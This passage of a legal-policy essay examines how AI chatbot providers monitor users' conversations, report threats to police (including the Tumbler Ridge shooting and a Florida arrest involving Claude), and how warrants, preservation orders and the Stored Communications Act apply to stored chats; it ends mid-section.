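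The limits of the rule matter for cross-conversation monitoring. Suppose the reviewer reads two of Marta's five chats and sends the police all of them. Under *Ackerman*, the police would need a warrant to read the other three. The Eleventh Circuit similarly held that an agent could watch, without a warrant, a video that a private person had already seen, but not one that the person hadn't. In its view, the scope of a private search depends more on which items somebody examined than on how closely they examined them.

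A prosecutor could answer with another Eleventh Circuit case, in which a private party opened one of 13 boxes on a shrink-wrapped pallet and agents could then search the other 12 because the whole pallet counted as one package. Whether a chat account is one package or many is an open question. An email with four attachments seems the closer comparison, since each of Marta's chats deals with a different part of her life and reading one reveals little about the next. If courts agree, the private search rule would work against aggregation here, because police would have to justify opening each unread chat.

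The rule gives less protection against summaries. A program might compare all five chats and write a paragraph about Marta, and a reviewer might read only that paragraph before sending it to the police. The police could probably read it without a warrant, as private information the company chose to share. They would still need a warrant to open the chats, but the paragraph would help them get one. A mistake in it, such as the suggestion that Marta wants the tablets to end her life, could then reach a judge before any person had checked it against what she wrote.

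### When the police ask

If a detective asks a provider to watch a particular user and report back, and the provider would not otherwise have looked, the monitoring counts as the government's under both of the Tenth Circuit's questions. It would normally need a warrant or another court order. This is the clearest situation in which a provider's own checks could become state action without a new law.

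The question is harder when the provider already checks everybody and the police only supply a name. Courts have held that a company can still have a genuine business reason for its work even though the police benefit from it. But under *Ackerman*, a private party can be a government agent even if it also has some private purpose. A sensible test is whether the provider treated this user differently. If it kept the chats for longer, lowered the classifier's threshold or assigned a reviewer because the police named the user, it was no longer just following its own policy.

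### Laws that make monitoring compulsory

Companies have kept winning these cases because they chose to scan. In *Rosenschein* the judges relied on the statute's provision that providers need not search. If Congress instead required providers to check every conversation, they could no longer claim to be acting only for their own ends. Under *Skinner*, such a requirement, or even a strong enough push from the government, can make the search the government's. Every check would then have to be justified under the Fourth Amendment, including checks on people nobody suspected of anything.

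This would not make every mandate unconstitutional. The *Skinner* tests were lawful without warrants because their purpose was to prevent train crashes rather than to convict drivers. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The Court held that the tests were unconstitutional without the patients' consent, because the programme's immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement. A compulsory check on chats would therefore be much easier to defend if it put a helpline number on Marta's screen than if it sent a report to the police.

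The first state laws take the safer approach of requiring companies to refer users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions, chatbots designed for a continuing relationship with the user, to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and to refer users who show them to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Even if a court treated these checks as state action, a defendant would have little to suppress, since no evidence goes to a prosecutor.

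A bill that made providers report threats they already knew about would resemble the child protection statute, and the existing cases would probably protect it. Harder cases would be laws that stop short of ordering providers to scan but excuse them from lawsuits if they monitor, or make monitoring a condition of a licence. The campaign group's brief quotes an older Supreme Court test under which "significant encouragement, either overt or covert" can be enough to make a private company's act the government's. The closest precedent is the case on optional railway tests, which were held to count as the government's own.

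Lawmakers might also set up a body like NCMEC to receive reports from AI companies. Under *Ackerman*, the Fourth Amendment would probably bind that body's staff even though it did not bind the companies, so the staff would need a warrant to open any chat that no company employee had read.

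## Reports to the police: Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest

AI providers in the United States report threats of violence voluntarily, so each company sets its own rule. In 2026, OpenAI faced lawsuits for not reporting a user who later killed eight people, while Anthropic faced criticism for reporting users who said they had been joking or keeping a diary.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were hurt, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Over several days she had described scenes of gun violence that set off automated alerts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Israel National News summarised.

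The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The newspaper The Republic reports that the company found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI also argued that making too many referrals could lead to officers turning up unannounced and distressing young people.

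The ban achieved little because she opened a second account. Cross-conversation monitoring is well suited to this problem, since recognising a returning user whom OpenAI had already banned is far easier than predicting a shooting.

Nobody has published what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote to ChatGPT or how it answered. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the records, and the company refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). So outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied the threshold or the threshold was too high.

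The local police knew things that OpenAI's reviewers, who had only the chats, did not. Officers had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. An officer who remembered those guns might have taken a report of violent chats very seriously. The best argument for a lower reporting threshold is that it would let the police aggregate chats with what they already know. But the same argument would justify sending them a great deal of material about anyone they already have a file on.

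### OpenAI's changes and the Canadian response

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. Later in February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa. OpenAI then told him in a letter that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a user to the police even if the user had not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

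The province announced on 21 September that it had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. It alleges that the company's leaders overruled the review team's recommendation to make a referral, and that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. No court has tested these allegations. The last one will be difficult to prove, since the police had already taken guns from the home once and the attack happened anyway.

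Victims and their families have brought similar claims in California. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that a trial should be held in British Columbia because the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

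British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. This dispute may matter more to other users than the claim for damages, because a regulator that can see how a company decides whom to refer to the police can also object when the company refers too many people.

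### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 on the morning of 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun. The times come from the arrest report, as relayed in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

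The second message names no target. On its own, it could come from an angry gun owner, but read after the first message, it indicates that someone who has threatened a particular building is now armed. A monitor that checked each message separately would have missed the connection.

According to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems, which look for key phrases and potentially threatening content, passed these messages to a human review team because of their severity, and the team told the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. She said afterwards that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff.

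Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that Anthropic has not commented publicly on the case, so this sequence of events rests on what investigators wrote. It matches the company's general description of its classifiers and reviewers. On 30 September prosecutors filed a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, and the court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. Later news reports have not given an outcome.

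The diary remark may matter in court. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), Florida's law covers written threats to kill someone or carry out a mass shooting only if the writer sends them in a way that lets another person see them. The most obvious readers here are Anthropic's reviewers. A prosecutor could argue that she sent the threat to a company that reads such messages, while a defence lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine. If the prosecutor is right, the monitoring that detected the threat also helped to make it a crime, since the same words in a paper notebook would not have been sent to anyone.

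She may also have a constitutional defence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. That is harder to show if the speaker thought nobody would read them, though it would be easier for a user who had seen the sheriff's statement, made after the arrest, that "you are never truly anonymous".

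The reviewers may still have been right to act, since the messages named a real target and mentioned a gun. A reviewer who took no action would have had a much weaker excuse than OpenAI had in June 2025.

### Other referrals, and threats against Anthropic itself

The reports from other cases vary a good deal in strength. In August a different Florida man was arrested after OpenAI reported him to the FBI for repeatedly telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). A detailed plan against a particular person is the clearest case for a referral, and it would probably have met even the old threshold.

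On a Friday afternoon in August, about six weeks before the Florida woman's messages, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned the account and told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on The San Francisco Standard. Anthropic confirmed this case, calling it "our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

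The gap of more than three days is awkward for the company, because its staff either believed he was about to attack and waited a long time, or reported him for something less than an emergency.

Anthropic also declined to show officers the messages, citing internal policy, according to the reporter Daniel Boguslaw in The American Prospect. He objects that the company accused a user and then withheld the evidence. There is a case for withholding it, since the police could still have gone to a judge for the chats. But whether a remark is a joke depends heavily on its wording, and officers can't judge that from the company's description alone.

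*앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports the most recent case. On 24 November, a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, disliked an answer from Claude and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced him partly through his IP address and went to his flat on 2 December with a special operations unit on standby. They found no explosives, accepted that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot.

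In San Francisco and in Namyangju, Anthropic was judging threats against itself. It has reason to take them seriously, because days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But a company may well judge an angry customer more harshly when it is the possible victim than when another business is.

Boguslaw describes a related "person-of-interest process", which Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July its security staff use to follow worrying behaviour over time. The newspaper reported that the staff had been tracking several people before they were reported to the police. Boguslaw does not establish whether this process uses Claude conversations. If it does, it would be monitoring across conversations to protect the company's staff rather than to prevent misuse of its product. Anthropic's promise to use its 30-day logs only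 for safety could be read to allow this.

### The emergency exception

American providers can make these reports because of an exception in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. The exception lets a provider disclose contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A matching exception covers account records, such as names and IP addresses.

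The exception allows disclosure but does not require it, and no judge approves the disclosure beforehand. The good-faith test depends on what the company believed, so a provider that honestly mistakes a joke for a plan has not broken the rule. The Fourth Amendment usually will not apply to the company's check either, because the government did not order it.

The exception does limit how much a company may send, because it covers only communications "relating to the emergency". If Marta threatened her husband in one chat, a provider could pass on that chat and perhaps an earlier one about a weapon, but it would struggle to justify sending the chat about her lease. A company that compares many conversations will find more that seem related, so the limit is weaker for a provider with a long archive.

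Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and a company might argue that it does not cover a conversation with a machine. If that argument succeeded, the company's privacy policy would be the main restraint. The Act also defines a government body as an American one, which may be why the Korean threat went through the FBI. This definition makes the legal basis for calling the RCMP directly less clear than the lawsuit's "one telephone call" suggests.

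### What the companies say they will do

Anthropic's published wording is broader than the Act's in one respect, because it also covers harm to property. Its policy on government requests describes an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death", but its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". A threat to burn down an empty warehouse would fit only the privacy policy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on hacking, fraud and other abuse of Claude, says only that the company shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate".

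Brinsa complains that these policies describe what Anthropic may do but not who decides, how fast, or what happens to flagged conversations that fall short of the threshold for a police report. This seems right, and the users in those conversations should worry most, because unlike people the police visit, they may never find out they were flagged.

OpenAI has been somewhat more specific. In August 2025 it said that a small trained team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and that it may refer a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so private. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI relaxed the test for violence against others, but users can't tell from the word "flexible" when it will now refer a case.

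### A friend instead of the police

OpenAI has another route for users who may hurt themselves. Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults, lets a user name a friend, relative or carer in advance. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm and trained reviewers agree, OpenAI notifies that person. The notice gives the general reason and encourages the contact to get in touch with the user, but includes no transcript.

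This avoids most of the objections to a police report. The user has agreed to it and chosen the recipient, and a mistake leads to an awkward phone call rather than a police visit. A friend may also know something that explains what the user wrote, such as that they are working on a novel.

Notifying a contact the user has chosen relies on that choice still being a good one. Suppose Marta named her husband two years ago and is now planning to leave him. If a program wrongly concluded from her chats that she might be suicidal, the notice would go to him. He would learn only that she might be in danger, but he would start watching her closely in the week she planned to go. OpenAI could reduce this risk by regularly asking users to confirm their contact.

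The feature could not have helped in Tumbler Ridge or Florida either, where the danger was to other people. A user who means to hurt others has little reason to nominate someone who might intervene.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

Whether a company should report more users depends largely on how many of the people it flags are dangerous. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly flags people who are not planning an attack. For example, if a hypothetical chatbot had 100 million users and 100 of them were planning a real attack, a classifier that caught 90% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people.

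It finds 90 of the 100 attackers but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, about 100,000 people. If the company forwarded every flag, the police would have to investigate about 1,100 people for each attacker they found.

Human reviewers change this a great deal. The table assumes that they refer 90% of the real attackers they see, and shows the result for two rates at which they wrongly refer everyone else.

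| Invented example | Attackers | Other people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | One in a million |
| Users the classifier flags | 90 | About 100,000 | About one in 1,100 |
| Users reviewers refer, if they wrongly refer 1% of the others | 81 | About 1,000 | About one in 13 |
| Users reviewers refer, if they wrongly refer 0.1% of the others | 81 | About 100 | Nearly half |

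Careful reviewers would therefore give the police a list they could work through. The company could also afford the reviews, since 100,000 of them at ten minutes each would occupy about nine full-time employees for a year. It is harder to justify having people at the company read the private conversations of 100,000 users who had done nothing wrong to find 90 who had.

The reviewers also miss nine attackers whom the classifier had caught, and real reviewers may do worse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI deactivated a stalker's account after a flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human team reviewed it the next day. The account's chats included one titled "Violence list expansion" and named particular people. The suit alleges that OpenAI still failed to warn those people or suspend his access.

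The example also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Often they won't be, because both read the same text, and a convincing thriller may fool both. Reading the user's other chats would help, but the company would then read far more of an innocent person's conversations to clear them of a suspicion it raised.

The same arithmetic applies to Tumbler Ridge. The attacker looks easy to spot in hindsight, but the reviewers saw her among other users who described gun violence and met no further test for a police report. If OpenAI banned 50 similar accounts that summer and the other 49 users hurt nobody, a rule that caught her would have sent the police to 49 other homes. Many people would accept that, but fewer would if the number was 5,000. A court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent ought to ask how many similar accounts it banned, a figure the company can provide.

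### Whether people stop asking

Companies also have to consider people who never write the message because they know someone may read it. The best evidence on this predates chatbots, and much of it concerns the disclosures of June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could reach.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) found that after the disclosures, people searched Google less for terms that volunteers thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Jonathon Penney (2016) found a sudden fall in views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, followed by a lasting change in the trend. Reading such articles is lawful, and most of the readers who stayed away were presumably students, journalists and curious people.

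Both studies measured groups, so they can't show why any individual avoided a subject, and interest in a subject can fall for other reasons. They also concern monitoring by a government, and people may mind it less from a company. But a conversation reveals much more than a search term, so people might hold back more with a chatbot if they thought about it.

Griffin Edwards (2014) studied therapists' duty to warn, which is closer to a referral. After the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976, many American states required therapists to warn or protect people whom their patients threatened. Edwards compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that patients with violent thoughts stopped telling their therapists, or stopped going. This is a single study, and laws differ between states for many reasons.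 But if the estimate is even partly right, a lower threshold for reports could cause some deaths as well as prevent others, because it could deter people whom a conversation might have calmed.

Monitoring can deter people only if they know about it, and the Florida woman evidently did not think her conversations were monitored. A company could tell users plainly, next to the text box, that it reports imminent threats against others but not questions about suicide. That would probably deter fewer people than a vague warning, since someone in Marta's position could ask about her tablets without wondering whether the police would contact her.

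## Court orders and warrants for stored chats

An AI provider decides whether to report a user to the police, but it has far less choice when a court orders it to hand over chats. The people who ask for such orders may want the chats for reasons unrelated to safety. The largest demand so far came from newspapers in a copyright case.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and the evidence was in users' chats. They worried that this evidence was disappearing, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the conversation.

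On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete "until further order of the Court" (quoted in Warren 2025, *The Surveillance State*). The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, even where a privacy law required OpenAI to erase them. It applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API traffic, but exempted Enterprise and Edu customers and API customers with zero data retention.

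OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June, noting that OpenAI's own terms let the company keep data for legal reasons. A ChatGPT user who tried to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected that description in a footnote, arguing that the courts are not a law enforcement agency.

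That fairly describes her purpose, but it leaves out what other people could do with the archive. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. While the order was in force, a detective with a warrant in July could have obtained a chat that the user had deleted in May.

Warren, a lawyer, argues that the order was an unconstitutional seizure, and that officials should not be able to treat the archive as ordinary business records when a court created it. The seizure claim is harder to win because courts routinely order parties to preserve documents, although nearly all the documents here came from people with no part in the lawsuit. His argument about business records is stronger because the third-party doctrine assumes that customers chose to leave their records with a company, which isn't true of users who deleted their chats.

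In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, and the publishers could still ask for them. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) tell lawyers to warn their clients that deleting a conversation clears it from the screen but not from the server.

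If Marta had asked her five questions in June 2025 and deleted each chat the same evening, OpenAI would still have had all five that autumn. A bank with zero data retention would not have had this problem, because OpenAI was not storing its prompts.

### A sample of 20 million

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. It offered instead to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

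In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Both accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought the safeguards protected it well enough. The sample was a small part of OpenAI's tens of billions of conversations, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see what remained. OpenAI had compared the logs to wiretapped phone calls, which an appeals court had treated with particular care in an earlier case. Stein answered that ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, so nobody had recorded them in secret.

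A random sample also protects people against aggregation. Suppose OpenAI held 10 billion conversations. A sample of 20 million would include one in 500, so the chance that it included any two particular chats of Marta's would be one in 250,000. A lawyer might see her question about custody, but would almost certainly not also see the one about the bus. The preservation order gave her no such protection, because it required OpenAI to keep each user's whole history.

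Removing names is less reliable. Marta's letter to her employer might identify her even without a signature, so an editor would also have to cut the branch, the city and the job. OpenAI seems to have cut a great deal from the sample it produced in December 2025, which the publishers say had so many redactions that the court called it unusable. Removing everything that could identify a chat's author may leave it useless as evidence.

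In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They rely partly on April testimony from an OpenAI privacy engineer, who they say disclosed that the company already had a set of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the Times sued, and had used it to measure copying. OpenAI had told the court that searching its logs would be burdensome and would put users' privacy at risk. If the publishers have described the testimony correctly, OpenAI was objecting to a kind of search it had already run for its own benefit. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on 2 November.

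### Warrants for one person's chats

Police often get chats without requesting them from the provider. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers his passcode, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. In a prosecution over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, the charging documents cite a question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. The provider's stored chats become important when the suspect has wiped the phone, or when the police do not know whose phone to take.

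The first known federal warrant to OpenAI came from a child exploitation investigation in Maine, where agents knew their suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two of his ChatGPT prompts, both unrelated to the crime. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant cited that prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025 and ChatGPT's replies, and ordered OpenAI to identify the account holder.

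The FBI has also served a warrant on Elon Musk's company xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its chatbot, Grok. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn takes the two cases as a sign that federal agencies expect to need a warrant for chats. Pfefferkorn admits the evidence is thin, since the Maine agent may have copied the legal wording from a template for email.

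Defendants have had little success in keeping their chats from prosecutors. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a defendant charged with securities fraud. Kim argued that the search would expose his defence because he had used AI to research his case. The judge left him free to claim that particular chats were privileged, but the government argued that a chatbot is not a lawyer.

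Judge Jed Rakoff had accepted much the same answer in February, in *United States v. Heppner*. The defendant had used Claude to work through his defence, and agents found the results on devices they had seized. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover the results. He relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which states that the company may disclose data to the authorities. He also cited a remark Stein had made no more than six weeks earlier, in a newspaper copyright case, that ChatGPT users give up their words voluntarily.

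The lack of attorney-client privilege in a chat does not by itself mean that people have no Fourth Amendment rights in it, though prosecutors may argue that it does. A diary isn't covered by attorney-client privilege, for example, but the police still need a warrant to take one from a bedroom drawer.

Few of these demands are public, and the companies' own counts have been low. OpenAI reported 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and handed over information on 132 accounts in response. Pfefferkorn calls the volume "shockingly minuscule" for a company with so many users. The volume may grow, as it did for geofence warrants sent to Google, which rose more than tenfold between 2018 and 2020 and at one point made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants AI companies to publish regular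 counts that list bulk demands separately, and to warn users before complying so that users can object.

A short retention period gives a suspect limited protection, because federal law lets the police require a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. They do not need a judge's approval for this. Kerr argued in a 2021 article that copying an account this way is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. If he is wrong, a detective who suspects a user of planning to abduct her child can have her chats preserved on the 29th day of a 30-day retention period.

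### Whether chats are like emails

The holding in *Chatrie* covers only phone location records, so anything the case implies about chatbots is inference from its reasoning.

Much of that reasoning applies to chat histories. Kagan likened Location History to a user's own emails and documents, and called it a personal journal that users consult and edit. A chat history is more like a journal than Location History is, because Marta wrote her half of it and can reread or delete it, whereas Google's software compiled the location log automatically.

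Kerr's brief also helps the argument that the Fourth Amendment protects stored chats, although he was supporting the government. He accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in what he called "virtual private lockers" online, but argued that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over his records to claim those rights. Someone who writes, rereads and deletes chats has much more control over them than Chatrie had over his records.

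Suarez and Mieczkowski start from *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's emails. They use *Warshak* to argue that a user's words are private, and *Chatrie* to answer the objection that the user shared them with a company. They would not rely on *Chatrie* alone because it grew out of a right to privacy in one's movements. Starting with *Warshak* seems safer, though that decision binds only the federal courts in four states.

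The government has several replies. It can say that nobody has to use a chatbot, but Kagan rejected the same argument about Location History.

A better reply is that a chatbot company is the recipient of its users' messages, as OpenAI was of Marta's, while an email provider carries messages to somebody else. The writer of a letter can't complain if the recipient shows it to the police. In his *Chatrie* dissent, Alito made a related point when he wrote that Google was "no neutral custodian", because it used location data for its own business.

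The comparison with a letter fails because the recipients differ. A friend who reads a confession learns what it says and may decide to pass it on. Marta asked a program about buses, and no one at OpenAI need ever learn that she did. Kagan thought that users don't truly share information unless they want a third party to see or use it. Marta shared her words to the extent that OpenAI's computers have to use them to answer her, but she hasn't chosen to confide in its staff.

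This defence gets weaker the more openly a provider reads its users' chats. Alito noted that Google had told its users it might share their location with the police, but this did not persuade the majority. AI providers go further, telling users that programs check conversations for misuse and that employees may read some of them. The judges in *Warshak* thought that a company's right to look at emails did not by itself end their privacy, but that announcing an intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" them might. Monitoring across conversations comes close to that description.

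A thorough safety programme could therefore weaken users' protection against the police, though its designers presumably don't intend this. Lawsuits meant to protect privacy might add to the problem. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they prove it, a prosecutor could cite their victory as evidence that chats are not private.

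Most judges would probably reject the idea that safety review gives the police unrestricted access to chats. The *Warshak* court compared email customers to hotel guests, who keep their privacy even though maids come in to clean, and the same reasoning could apply to someone who knows that a classifier scores her messages. But the outcome could depend on the provider's terms and how many people actually read the chats, so customers of different providers might have different rights.

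The last reply is that *Chatrie* was about location. A lower court could limit the ruling by treating a prompt as a long search query and following Alito, who thought Google searches still fell under the third-party doctrine. Solove doesn't expect that limit to last. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026), he says the ruling dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine, though he also thinks warrants alone are not enough protection.

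| What the police want from a company | Do they need a warrant? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location records | Normally yes | Supreme Court rulings in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* |
| The text of stored emails | Yes | A Sixth Circuit ruling; the Supreme Court has only used emails as a comparison |
| A known user's chats | Probably | Inference from the two lines above, and the warrants that agencies have sought so far |
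| Safety summaries and classifier scores about a user | Unclear | No ruling |

If courts accept that chats are private, they will have little need for the mosaic theory to decide when police need a warrant for them. Kagan refused to exempt any period of location data from the warrant requirement, and a judge who followed her would protect one of Marta's chats as fully as all five. Aggregation would still matter for the records around the chats, such as her login times, which police can usually get with less than a warrant. A month of login times might show that she logs in only after her husband has gone to work.

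### The warrant rule in the Stored Communications Act

The police also have to follow the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law whose emergency exception lets providers report threats. A subpoena is enough for basic account details such as a name and address. Other records, including login histories, normally require a court order of the kind the police used in *Carpenter*. The contents of communications require a warrant, but the text of the Act lets the police use a subpoena or court order instead if a message is more than 180 days old or is held by a company that merely stores it, provided they notify the customer.

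Congress wrote that rule when few people left mail on a server for six months. Taken literally, it would give Marta's chats less protection as they got older, even though an older archive reveals more. The Sixth Circuit held in *Warshak* that the government could not constitutionally rely on the rule to obtain emails without a warrant, and large technology companies have since begun requiring a warrant before they hand over contents. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or an equivalent. xAI's is less clear, referring to a "subpoena, court order, or warrant", and EFF thinks Anthropic could be more precise.

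A company might argue that the Act protects only messages between people, not chats with a machine. Pfefferkorn answers that visiting a website has always meant exchanging messages with a machine, and that courts have readily called those exchanges electronic communications for over 20 years. Courts have also treated search terms as contents. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt can count as an electronic communication even if no second person is involved. The panel of lawyers in Perkins Coie's account agreed that this was the better reading, but thought that the Act's outdated definitions might lead a court to decide otherwise.

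The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. That definition covers the model's replies as well as the user's prompts. It arguably also covers a safety summary recording that a user has talked about suicide, since it describes what her chats meant. But a prosecutor would call the summary the company's own record and ask for it with a court order.

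The panel pointed out that the Act gives defendants no way to exclude evidence that the police obtained in breach of it. A defendant whose chats the police obtained without a warrant has to rely on the Fourth Amendment to exclude them, so the constitutional argument matters even if the Act plainly covers chatbots.

### The Snap case

Adrian Pina is awaiting trial in California on a charge of murdering his brother, Samuel. His lawyers wanted two years of Samuel's private messages and posts from Snap, which runs Snapchat, and from Meta, hoping to show that Samuel was violent. The companies objected, citing the Stored Communications Act, which generally stops providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, even with a subpoena.

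In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Stored Communications Act did not protect the messages, because the companies look at their customers' data and use it for their own business. The Act covers companies that hold messages to deliver them, back them up or store them, and the judges thought it did not cover a company that also mines the messages for its own purposes. They let the trial judge examine the material privately before deciding what Pina's lawyers could see, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*.

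The reasoning would apply to nearly every consumer chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic both run safety checks on stored chats, and both train on them if the user's settings allow it. If that put them outside the Act, only their own policies and other laws would limit whom they could give chats to. Marta's husband could then subpoena OpenAI for her chats in a custody case. At present, his lawyers would normally have to demand them from Marta, who would know about the request and could object.

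EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Mozilla Corporation filed a joint brief urging the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. EFF argues that users reasonably expect providers not to pass on their messages, even though the providers can access them. MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025) reports that Pina's lawyers told the court the companies and their supporters have misread the Act. Pina has a real grievance, because the prosecution can get a warrant for the same messages and a defendant cannot.

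EFF's argument is more convincing on safety checks. The Act lets a provider disclose messages when necessary to protect its own rights or property, so Congress evidently expected providers to look at some messages. A rule that removed protection from any company that checked for fraud would also penalize careful companies. Training is harder to defend, because a company that uses Marta's chats to build its next product is not storing them solely for her. A court could sensibly treat the two uses differently. If it did, the training setting in a user's account would affect who could obtain the chats.

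The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The firm's page still listed no decision in July 2026.

### Everyone who typed a given prompt

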